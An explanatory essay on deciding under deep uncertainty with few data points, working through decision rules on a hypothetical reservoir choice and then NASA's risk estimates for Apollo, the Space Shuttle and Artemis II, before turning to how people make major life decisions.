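# Deciding under deep uncertainty with few data points

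## What it means to decide with few data points

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard tools developed around games of chance, insurance and repeated experiments, where the same kind of event happens many times and people can count how often each outcome occurs. Many large decisions have no such record, such as a city's one-time decision to build a flood barrier or a person's decision whether to become a parent. People make these choices by revising a rough probability as limited evidence comes in, drawing on the experience of others, planning for more than one outcome, or choosing an option that does tolerably well in most futures.

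An imaginary town needs a reservoir. It can build a large one, a small one, or a small one on foundations strong enough to carry a higher dam later. If the next fifty years are dry, the small reservoir will leave people short of water. If they are wet, the large one will have flooded a valley and used up the town's money for little benefit. A data point here is one observed outcome of the same kind of choice or event as the one at hand. The town has almost none, because its seventy years of river measurements describe the old climate, and nobody on the council has seen how any of the three reservoirs performs in the new one.

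### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. Some can be worked out by reasoning alone. A perfect die has a one in six chance of landing on six because it is symmetrical. Others have to be measured, so insurers count fires to learn what share of buildings will burn down. Knight called the third kind estimates, which are made when there is no valid basis for sorting cases into classes. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large extension to a factory. The manufacturer calculates a best guess and also forms an opinion of how good that guess is. But there are too few similar extensions to tabulate, and Knight thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that the guess is wrong. He called the first two kinds "risk" and the third "uncertainty".

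Knight qualified this by writing that nothing is absolutely unique, and that with a loose enough idea of similarity one could always count how many factory extensions had succeeded. In modern terms, the manufacturer would be basing a forecast on a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the new one. Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on such a count, but forecasters of large projects now do.

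An event can be unique, the data about it can be few, and its probability can be unknown. These three conditions are easily confused, but each can occur without the others.

A unique event can have a known probability. Knight's example, in the book's next chapter, is a gambler who knows the odds and places every bet at a different game. The laws of probability hold for that gambler as well as for one who keeps playing the same game. A newly made die has produced no data, but its chance of a six is still one in six. A new operation that surgeons have tried on four patients has few data but is not unique, since thousands more patients may follow. Estimating a rate from so few trials is a separate problem, which arose early and painfully in crewed spaceflight. The town's river gauge has seventy data points on a yearly event, yet the probability of a dry year from now on is unknown, because nobody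 can say how far the old proportions will hold.

Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty made no difference to how a person acts when deciding only once. An insurer can pool thousands of houses and turn fire into a predictable cost. A person facing a single case has nothing to pool, so they express their opinion as odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. A person who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as though the colours were equally likely, even if the true mix is three to one. Knight added that few decisions are wholly isolated, since good and bad luck partly cancel over a lifetime. His exception was a decision with a whole fortune or a life at stake, and the reservoir decision comes close to that.

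Policy analysts needed a wider term, partly because their clients disagree. In the RAND Corporation study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) apply "deep uncertainty" to decisions where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. In the town, hydrologists may disagree about how warming changes the river's flow, or they may share a model but differ on the chance of drought. Or everybody may accept the forecasts, while the farmer whose land lies in the valley and the brewer downstream value a full reservoir very differently. Because the definition includes disagreement, a council of five members who are each perfectly confident in a different forecast is in deep uncertainty, even though none of them feels uncertain.

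Deep uncertainty also comes in degrees. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a ranking by Warren Walker and colleagues that starts just below certainty, with cases that statistics describe adequately. Lower down, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Below that, the science is too weak to support a list, and at the lowest level people do not know that they do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level near the top for imprecise probabilities, where someone can say only that a probability is between 0.2 and 0.5. Many practical decisions seem to belong at that level, and the reservoir may be one of them.

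### Small worlds and large ones

The usual way to set out a decision goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). It is a table with the available acts down the side, the possible states of the world across the top, and the outcome of each act in each state in the cells. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Most cooks use the saucer, even though it is never the best choice in hindsight. If the egg is good, breaking it straight into the bowl would have saved washing the saucer, and if it is rotten, throwing it away unopened would have done the same.

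Savage treated a whole plan as a single act, so "Break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" is one row of the table. A contingency plan, a decision made in advance about what to do if a stated event occurs, therefore belongs in the initial choice. The town's third option includes one, since the town would build a small dam and raise it if the water fell below a third of capacity two summers running. The water level is the trigger, the observable value that sets off the next step.

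Savage knew that little of life fits in such a table. Taken to its limit, his method would require a person to make a single choice now that settled every detail of the rest of their life, which he called "utterly ridiculous". People cannot even plan a picnic that way. They can, however, apply the method to a small world, a simplified problem with a short list of acts and states. Savage admitted that he had no rule for deciding what a small world should include.

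In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) thinks later economists forgot this restriction. He reads Savage's axioms as requiring only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, not that the probabilities behind them be any good. A person becomes consistent by imagining each thing they might learn, noticing where their gut reactions clash, and adjusting. That works only if they can list in advance what they might learn. Binmore argues that when they learn something not on the list, it can be reasonable to start over instead of revising their old probabilities.

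In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, Sam Savage (2020), Leonard Savage's son, accepts that small-world models do not solve large-world problems but still defends building them. Knowing that one and one make two does not make someone an accountant or uncover fraud, but an accountant who doesn't know it is useless. The two views are compatible. A two-column table is useful for the reservoir decision, as long as the council remembers that it leaves out the possibility of the city upstream diverting the river.

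### Revising a probability

Within a small world, the rule for learning is Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, called the prior, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose the town's engineer gives a dry future a prior probability of 0.2, and a climate study then predicts a dry future. The engineer estimates that such a study would make this prediction 60 per cent of the time if the future were going to be dry, and 30 per cent of the time if it were going to be wet. Of a hundred towns in the same position, 20 face a dry future, and 12 of those get a prediction of "dry". The other 80 face a wet future, and 24 of those get the same prediction. The prediction is therefore right for 12 of the 36 towns that receive it, so the engineer's probability of a dry future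 rises from 0.2 to one third.

A colleague who began at 0.4 and read the same study would end at about 0.57. A long run of independent studies would bring the two estimates together almost regardless of where they started, but a single weak study leaves most of the gap in place. When data are few, the answer depends heavily on the prior, which is the main difficulty with Bayesian updating in such cases. The answer also depends on the 60 and the 30, which are guesses about how good such studies are.

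### One table, several rules

The figures below represent how good each result would be for the town overall. A choice's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the result of the best choice for that future.

| Reservoir | Dry future | Wet future | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Small | 10 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Extendable | 45 | 90 | 45 | 15 |

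Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces it to Abraham Wald and the statistical decision theory of the 1940s. Here it picks the large reservoir, which yields 60 whatever happens. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it can be applied when none are known, but it ignores them when they are available. Lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics, quote Leonard Savage in 1951 calling the rule (in its equivalent form for losses, minimax) "ultra-pessimistic" and objecting that in some cases no amount of relevant evidence would change the choice of a person who followed it. The reservoir is such a case. If excellent research cut the chance of a dry future to one in a hundred, the small reservoir would be worth 99.1 on average, but a town following maximin would still build the large one for 60.

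Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best result is 60 in a dry future and 100 in a wet one, so the largest regret is 40 for the large reservoir, 50 for the small one and 15 for the extendable one. The town builds the extendable one. Savage did not think this rule ultra-pessimistic, but under it an option the town rejects can still change its choice. Suppose a salesman offers the council a desalination plant worth 100 in a dry future and nothing in a wet one. The best dry result is now 100, and the largest regrets become 40 for the large reservoir, 90 for the small, 55 for the extendable and 100 for the plant. The council rejects the plant, which has the largest regret of the four, but switches from the extendable reservoir to the large one because of the offer. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Bayesian Mindset*, gives a reversal of this kind as an example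 of the unappealing behaviour that, according to formal theorems, follows from departing from expected utility.

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. If the town requires at least 40 in either future, the large and extendable reservoirs pass and the small one fails. The rule gives no way to choose between the two that pass, and the result depends heavily on the standard. Only the large reservoir passes if the standard is 50, and no option passes if it is 70. Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish satisficing from robustness because an option can be good enough in one future and terrible in another. A robust strategy performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

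Expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In Karnofsky's example, a 1 per cent chance of collecting a $500 refund from travel insurance is worth $5, so a $10 policy is a bad buy. For the town, if p is the chance of a dry future, the large reservoir has an expected value of 60 for any p, the small one 100 − 90p, and the extendable one 90 − 45p. The small reservoir has the highest expected value when p is below about 0.22, the extendable one from there up to about 0.67, and the large one above that.

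The modern case for expected utility doesn't depend on results averaging out over many decisions, so it can apply to a town that decides only once. It rests on theorems like Savage's, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising an expected value. How much weight a council with one valley to flood should give these theorems depends on how much it cares about consistency compared with, say, never running out of water. The council can include some of its concern about running out in the calculation by giving that outcome a very low score.

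The middle band is wide enough that even a vague probability can settle the choice. Cold Takes describes a way to get a probability from someone who claims not to have one, using a hypothetical ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The most the person would pay for the ticket gives the low end of their probability, and the least they would sell it for gives the high end. If the town's engineer would pay up to $25 for a ticket on a dry future and would not sell for less than $60, the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.60. The extendable reservoir has the highest expected value across that whole range, so the engineer doesn't need a more precise estimate. The engineer and the colleague, who put the probability at one third and 0.57 after reading the climate study, don't need to resolve their disagreement either, because both estimates favor the same reservoir. Even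 a range that crosses an edge of the band does limited harm, since the two competing options are worth nearly the same close to the edge.

Suppose instead that one councillor puts the chance of a dry future at 0.1, another puts it at 0.8, and neither will change their estimate. By expected utility, the first should vote for the small reservoir and the second for the large. The choice of rule now matters, because maximin selects the large reservoir, satisficing at 40 rules out the small one, and minimax regret selects the extendable one, which neither councillor ranks first. Judged by each councillor's own probability, the extendable reservoir is only 5.5 points worse than the first councillor's favourite and 6 points worse than the second's, whereas accepting the other's favourite would leave each more than 30 points worse off. Decision theorists still dispute whether a council that settles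 on the extendable reservoir this way has implicitly assumed a middling probability.

The payoffs are guesses as well. If raising the dam later proves expensive, so that the extendable reservoir yields 35 in a dry future instead of 45, its band shrinks to between about 0.29 and 0.55. The engineer's range then extends past both ends of the band, and the option fails the standard of 40, though its largest regret, 25, is still the smallest of the three. The option remains in contention because the town can act again after learning something. Lempert and colleagues observe that robust strategies are often adaptive in this way, and Sam Savage similarly concludes that the more ways people have prepared to respond to what happens, the less they need to look ahead before acting.

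Real decisions rarely come with complete data. Some data was missing in each of the nine cases that follow, and we ask four questions to show how people filled the gaps or managed without. What data did they have? What did they use in place of the data they lacked? What had they planned in case the estimate was wrong? And what was the result of a formal probabilistic analysis, or what would it have been if anyone had done one?

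## Estimating the chance of disaster from a few crewed spaceflights

A space agency has to decide whether a new spacecraft is safe enough to carry people before it has flown more than a few times. NASA faced that decision with the Apollo Moon landings in the 1960s, with the Space Shuttle from 1981, and with Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. During Apollo, NASA calculated a probability of success and then abandoned the calculation. The Shuttle's managers believed a risk estimate that was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. Before Artemis II, officials declined to give a number.

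### Apollo

NASA had no data on complete lunar missions when it began planning its first, but it did have records for many of the parts, because similar engines, pumps and rockets had run before. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates a whole mission's chance of failure from the chances that its parts will fail. Analysts list the ways the mission can fail, estimate the chance of each from test records or judgement, and combine the results. Small risks accumulate quickly, so a mission with sixty essential steps that each work 95 per cent of the time succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time.

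NASA's analysts put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at under 5 per cent in a full assessment during Apollo, according to Jones (2019) in *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk*. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if the public saw them, and the agency cancelled the work. The team that drew up Apollo's first designs had calculated that they would lose thirty astronauts before bringing three home, even if every element worked as well as any before it. The astronauts Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins were more hopeful, rating their own chances of survival on the first landing at 50-50, as Jones notes in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019).

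Without numerical risk estimates, NASA relied on careful design and backup systems. The capsule sat on top of the rocket and had a launch abort system that could pull it clear of a failing booster. NASA became much more careful after a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. The cabin held pure oxygen, in which materials burn fiercely, and fires in pure oxygen had already killed people elsewhere. Yet Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that nobody had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft. After the fire, anyone in the programme could challenge a design at any time.

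Apollo landed on the Moon six times in seven attempts, and no crew died in space. If each attempt had had a 5 per cent chance of success, a record that good would occur about once in ten million programmes. The 5 per cent estimate was therefore far too low for the missions NASA flew. Either the analysts had been too pessimistic about the parts, or later work improved them. Jones favours the second explanation and thinks awareness of the danger drove that work. NASA took the success as evidence for the first. Its head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that attention to design was what reduced risk.

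However, seven safe returns are weak evidence that the risk is small. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports that the inspector general, who audits the agency, puts the chance of losing an Apollo crew at about 1 in 10. At that level of risk, there is a 48 per cent chance that seven missions in a row would all return their crews safely.

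### The Shuttle before Challenger

The Shuttle carried its crew in a winged orbiter beside a fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. It had no launch abort system and no way for the crew to escape if a booster failed on the way up. Jones blames this partly on confidence left over from Apollo and partly on the need to sell the Shuttle to Congress as cheap and routine.

The chance of losing at least one Shuttle in a hundred flights is 0.1 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000, and 87 per cent if it is 1 in 50. Designers who believed that a loss was nearly impossible would see little reason to carry an escape system, which is heavy and takes the place of cargo. The risk estimate therefore also affected whether NASA had a contingency plan in case the estimate was wrong.

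NASA avoided a numerical risk assessment of the whole Shuttle, but it had to estimate the chance that a launch accident would scatter the plutonium carried by the Galileo probe to Jupiter. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists two early predictions. In 1982 the contractor J. H. Wiggins Co. used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax, of another firm, made more use of failure records and estimated about 1 in 35.

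Jones explains why a contractor's study reported the same range as Wiggins. The contractor had found that solid-fuel boosters failed about 1 time in 40, but NASA's sponsor of the study disregarded that record and "decided to assume" a figure of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. In 1985, analysts at NASA's Johnson Space Center put the probability of a booster failure even lower, at 1 in 100,000.

In January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, a seal in one of Challenger's boosters failed. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA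 could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Feynman also reported an estimate that Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had based on other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came on early flights that exposed design errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, engineers might get below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was about double each of these rates. The estimate used the record of similar rockets as a proxy for data that the Shuttle did not yet have. NASA officials objected that the other rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".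 Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

For the Shuttle's main engines, Feynman used running time instead of flights. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, as engineers found and fixed faults. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implied at least one surprise per 500 engine-missions. NASA's managers again estimated 1 in 100,000, while the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000 and engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300.

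The managers' strongest evidence was the Shuttle's own record of 24 safe flights. Feynman objected that they had counted the flights as successes and ignored what had happened during them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments. On several flights hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them, which the designers had never intended. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut about three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this with a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but its design has failed and it has no margin of safety.

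Officials also modeled the erosion with a curve fitted to scattered measurements, some of which were twice as large as the curve predicted. Feynman accepted fitting such a curve but objected to trusting its predictions. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so officials could not rule out much deeper erosion on the next one.

### What the safe flights were worth

Even without the evidence from the O-rings, Bayes' rule shows how little 24 safe flights could establish. The observed failure rate was zero, but few people would believe that a rocket's chance of failure was zero. A Bayesian analyst combines the record with a prior, and for a failure rate it is convenient to express the prior as imaginary flights. Suppose that an analyst's initial opinion carries as much weight as *a* losses and *b* safe flights. Statisticians call a prior of this form a beta distribution.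 After *n* real flights with *k* losses, the probability of losing the next flight is

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

An analyst who considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely has a uniform prior, for which *a* and *b* are both 1. The formula then becomes (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. After 24 safe flights, it gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 26.

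If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴, so Bayes' rule gives each possible *p* a weight proportional to that chance. The average value of *p* is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)²⁴ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(25 × 26), divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)²⁴ over the same range, which is 1/25. The result is 1/26.

The uniform prior gives even odds that the rocket fails more than half the time, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is another common choice when little is known. It has the same effect as adding half a loss and half a safe flight to the record, and it puts more weight than the uniform prior on failure rates close to 0 and close to 1. After 24 safe flights and no losses, it gives a 1 in 50 chance of losing the next flight, about half the risk under the uniform prior.

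The table adds two more priors. The first is a rough version of Ullian's approach. It starts from 1 in 25, the doubled rate for mature rockets, and treats that history as worth 50 Shuttle flights. The weight of 50 is a judgement about how closely other rockets resemble the Shuttle. The second treats the managers' figure as if they had watched 100,000 flights and seen one loss. The last column covers all 135 Shuttle flights, so it includes the loss of Columbia in 2003.

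| Prior | Before any flights | After 24 safe flights | After Challenger | After 135 flights, 2 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 26 | 2 in 27 | 1 in 46 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 54 |
| Earlier rockets | 1 in 25 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 46 |
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,024 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

The first three priors give similar answers by the end, and the one based on earlier rockets was reasonable from the start. The managers' estimate barely moves during the safe flights. The loss of Challenger doubles it, but only to about 1 in 50,000, because one real loss is added to 100,000 imaginary flights. An analyst with this prior would need thousands more flights to reach a realistic figure.

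A person can be confident without being that stubborn. Suppose a manager had been 99 per cent sure that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight but gave a 1 per cent chance to its being 1 in 50. The 24 safe flights would hardly have changed this opinion, since a vehicle with a 1 in 50 risk gets through 24 flights 62 per cent of the time. But 24 safe flights followed by a loss are about 1,200 times as likely at 1 in 50 as at 1 in 100,000, so after Challenger the manager would have been about 93 per cent sure of the higher risk. Some people at NASA behaved more like someone with the stubborn prior. Jones reports that, even after the accident, the agency's chief engineer thought the risk was about 1 in 100,000.

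*Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight* describes simple calculations of this kind as a "gut check" on NASA's full risk assessments. With a reasonable prior, they produce similar estimates from far less information. According to the paper, dividing losses by flights can overestimate the risk when there have been few flights, as after Challenger, when that method gave 1 in 25. But NASA's later calculations suggest that even 1 in 25 may have been too low for the early Shuttle.

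### Other rockets and hindsight

After Challenger, NASA still had to launch Galileo, which carried plutonium. Statisticians combined the Shuttle's record with failure data from five military solid-rocket programmes and estimated the chance of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 60, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 in 578 to 1 in 21. The military data helped to estimate the risk, but the ends of the interval still differed by a factor of 27. Several Bayesian methods gave similar central estimates but very different intervals. Galileo launched safely in October 1989.

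*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's risk model, which by then drew on thirty years of flights and two fatal accidents, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. It estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after the accidents exposed them.

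This pattern conflicts with the rule of succession, which assumes that every flight has the same chance of failure. Benjamin and colleagues, using Hamlin's results, estimate that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40 per cent. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More foam then struck the orbiter during launch, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent. Anyone who counted only safe flights would have become more confident during this period. In 2003 a piece of foam broke Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died.

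Benjamin and colleagues used the model to estimate what a good risk assessment would have shown before Challenger, if NASA had done one. They first calculated the risk using everything known by the end of the programme. Then they recalculated it as if neither accident had happened, replacing the early risks of booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower values engineers assigned them at the end. Just before the 25th flight, the risk calculated with full knowledge was about five times the risk calculated without the accidents. If the real risk was around 1 in 10, even a detailed and honest analysis would have shown something like 1 in 50.

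They attribute the gap to unknown and underappreciated risks. Unknown risks are ones nobody has thought of, while underappreciated risks are ones people know about but judge to be much smaller than they are. Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks, since engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. The Apollo 1 fire also fits this description. In such cases, the engineers lacked realistic probabilities for the hazards, and a longer list of hazards would not have helped much because these were already listed or easy to add.

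Some other rockets show similar gaps between total and known risk. At the start, the total risk was about three times the known risk for Atlas, which was developed from scratch under moderate time pressure, and about ten times for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya, which were built in a great hurry. The two risks were about equal for Delta, which was built from an older rocket with its unreliable parts replaced. NASA and its counterparts had done no early risk assessments for these rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the ratios from how quickly the failure rates fell. They warn that other methods give quite different starting rates.

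Nuclear power allows a more direct comparison because analysts had published a prediction. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year for each reactor. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the prediction. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues judged that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that the study had counted properly.

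These ratios are rough. The Shuttle's "real" risk comes from a model that analysts adjusted after seeing which parts failed, and hindsight can make those failures look more likely than they were. The flight record is consistent with a risk of either 1 in 12 or 1 in 100 per flight. If the risk were 1 in 12, a run of 25 flights would include at most one loss about 37 per cent of the time. If it were 1 in 100, the same run would include at least one loss about 22 per cent of the time. The record fits 1 in 100,000 far less well, because the chance of any loss would then have been 1 in 4,000.

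Still, the errors for new systems were mostly underestimates, so an analyst can correct for them. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk, based on how similar programmes turned out. The margin is large for a new technology developed under pressure, and it falls to zero after about 125 flights if the failure rate has levelled off. For a vehicle like the early Shuttle, they would multiply the calculated risk by about five. The result then depends partly on which programmes the analyst counts as similar, a difficulty that also arises in forecasting the cost of large projects.

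### Artemis II

Artemis II was NASA's first crewed flight to the Moon in more than fifty years. Its rocket, the Space Launch System, and its capsule, Orion, had flown together once before, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022. Stahl (2026) points out in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that Orion did not have its full life support system on that flight.

The rule of succession is nearly useless with a single flight. After one success, the estimated chance of losing the next flight is 1 in 3 with a uniform prior and 1 in 4 with the Jeffreys prior. Both figures come almost entirely from the prior, and neither reflects what engineers know about rockets.

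At a briefing in March 2026, reporters pressed NASA officials for the chance that Artemis 2 would fail. Lori Glaze, who led the programme, said "I wouldn't actually put a number on it", and John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, cited "the small amount of data" (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). Honeycutt said that new rockets have succeeded on their first flight about half the time, and that a programme that flies regularly might expect to fail about 1 time in 50 on its second or third flight. Artemis had gone more than three years between flights, so he thought its risk was probably worse than 1 in 50 but better than 1 in 2.

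That is a range of probabilities, although Honeycutt preferred not to call it one. It was for the mission going to plan, not for the crew surviving, and a crew can survive a failed mission. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* described the odds as a little better than a coin toss, but Honeycutt had said that NASA was "in a much better position than that".

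Honeycutt also distrusted the numbers because, in NASA's models, tiny meteoroids and orbital debris were the largest single risk in human spaceflight, yet the trouble in both Shuttle disasters had started during launch. He worried that people could fool themselves with such a ranking. His worry is consistent with what Benjamin and colleagues found, but they would keep the calculation and add a margin for what it had probably missed.

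The inspector general did publish figures that same month, in a report on the future lunar landers. For the first two Artemis landings, the report gave a threshold of 1 in 30 for losing the crew over the whole mission, and 1 in 40 for the part at the Moon. A threshold is the most risk an agency will accept, which may differ from the risk a crew actually faces. These thresholds were also for landings, and Artemis II was only going to fly around the Moon. Still, 1 in 30 was the closest thing to an official number. An analyst who accepted the factor of five from the Shuttle would want a calculated risk of 1 in 150 before believing that a mission met the 1 in 30 threshold.

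NASA had put more effort into contingency plans for this flight than for the Shuttle. Orion carried spare batteries, parachutes and solar panels, and four identical flight computers. The crew's suits could keep them alive for up to six days. On its way to the Moon, the capsule followed a free-return path, so the Moon's gravity would swing it back towards Earth even if its engine failed. Such a path had helped to save the crew of Apollo 13. A free-return path works even if nobody predicted what would break, so it protects against many of the unknown risks that a calculation leaves out.

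But a free-return path can only bring the crew back to the top of the atmosphere. From there they depended on the heat shield, which had no backup, and the shield on Artemis I had come back damaged. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported more than 100 places where its protective material had worn away differently than engineers expected. As with the O-rings, the vehicle had returned safely even though an essential part had behaved in a way nobody intended.

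This time NASA delayed the next flight and looked for the cause. Engineers concluded that the heat shield's material, Avcoat, was not porous enough, so gas built up inside as it heated and cracked it. An almost identical shield was already installed for Artemis II, and Scientific American reported that replacing it would have meant a significant delay or more money. NASA kept the shield and changed the route through the atmosphere instead. Marín (2026) writes in *Artemisa II* that the new route was meant to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13.

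Some former astronauts and other critics argued that this was not enough. Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director who led an independent review, told Stahl that he had expected to tell the engineers their plan would never work. His team was persuaded after spending weeks on the evidence. Unlike in 1986, NASA had an explanation for the damage that it could test on the ground, and it changed the conditions it believed were responsible. But the decision still depended on that explanation being right, which only the crew's return would fully test.

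Artemis II launched on 1 April and splashed down safely on 10 April, but its safe return provided very little information about the risk. Suppose one analyst believed that the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 30, and another believed it was 1 in 100. The first would have expected a safe flight with probability 29/30, or about 0.967, and the second with probability 0.99. The ratio of these two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is about 0.976. An observer who had thought the two analysts equally likely to be right would now lower the probability that the first is right from 50 per cent to 49.4 per cent.

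It would take 97 safe flights in a row to make the 1 in 100 figure ten times as credible as the 1 in 30 figure. A single loss would have made the 1 in 30 figure 3.3 times as credible relative to the 1 in 100 figure, and it would have taken about fifty safe flights to cancel that out.

The condition of the heat shield was better evidence, at least about the shield. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed that it had performed as expected. Inspectors counted nine areas of lost material, compared with 103 on Artemis I. If the engineers had been wrong about the cause and the new route had made no difference, the second shield would be expected to have about a hundred again. Nine was therefore much more likely if their explanation was right. Measuring how well a part performed can help distinguish between two hypotheses after a single flight, even when the crew's survival is too weak as evidence to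 do so.

The flight also revealed a helium leak in Orion, unrelated to the shield, that will require a redesign, according to Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026). The evidence about the shield will only partly apply to the next mission. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that NASA is still testing samples from the Artemis II shield and that Artemis III will use a more permeable version of Avcoat. This version should let gas escape more easily, but no crew has yet returned from space behind it.

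## Using other people's experience to make life decisions

A person deciding whether to emigrate, change career or have a first child usually has no data points of their own. Someone deciding whether to have a child will never see how the other choice would have turned out. But millions of people have already made the same choice and will talk about it. Their experience can serve as a proxy, as the record of other rockets did for the Shuttle. Psychologists have found that even one stranger's report of an experience can predict a person's feelings about it more accurately than the person can. However, they found this with small events, and emigrating or having a child is a much larger one.

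### How people say they decide

In a survey of American adults aged 20 to 79, 658 people each described the ten biggest decisions of their lives. The most common were starting a new job, getting married, studying for a degree, having a child and buying a home. People rated 62 per cent of their decisions as very good and another 14 per cent as slightly good. They tended to give higher ratings to decisions they had taken advice on, thought about for longer and analysed more.

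*How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies of choices such as migration, career change and divorce in the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. People in every country relied mainly on simple strategies, and those who did were about as satisfied with the results as those who deliberated in more complex ways. In the Western countries, most people recommended complex strategies to others, a gap between advice and practice that the studies did not find elsewhere. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics in the Real World*, the researchers suggest that the pressure to be "rational" about such choices may come more from culture than from what works.

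The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025) describes some simple strategies that the same group had proposed earlier. One is tallying, which means counting the reasons for and against without weighing them. Someone with four reasons to emigrate and three to stay would go, even if one of the reasons to stay was a sick parent. This can make sense because the weights would be guesses anyway, and investors with short price records have similar reasons to prefer simple rules. Another strategy is to learn from people who have faced the same choice.

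The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In the American survey, people who described themselves as rational decision-makers rated their decisions only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation).

Both surveys also depend on what people say about their own past. A person whose move to Spain went well may remember planning it more carefully than they did. Easy decisions need little thought and usually turn out fine, while hard ones take months and may disappoint whatever the person does. So even if quick and slow deciders are equally satisfied, that doesn't show that someone with a hard decision could have skipped the months of thought. Nobody surveyed could report how the option they turned down would have gone.

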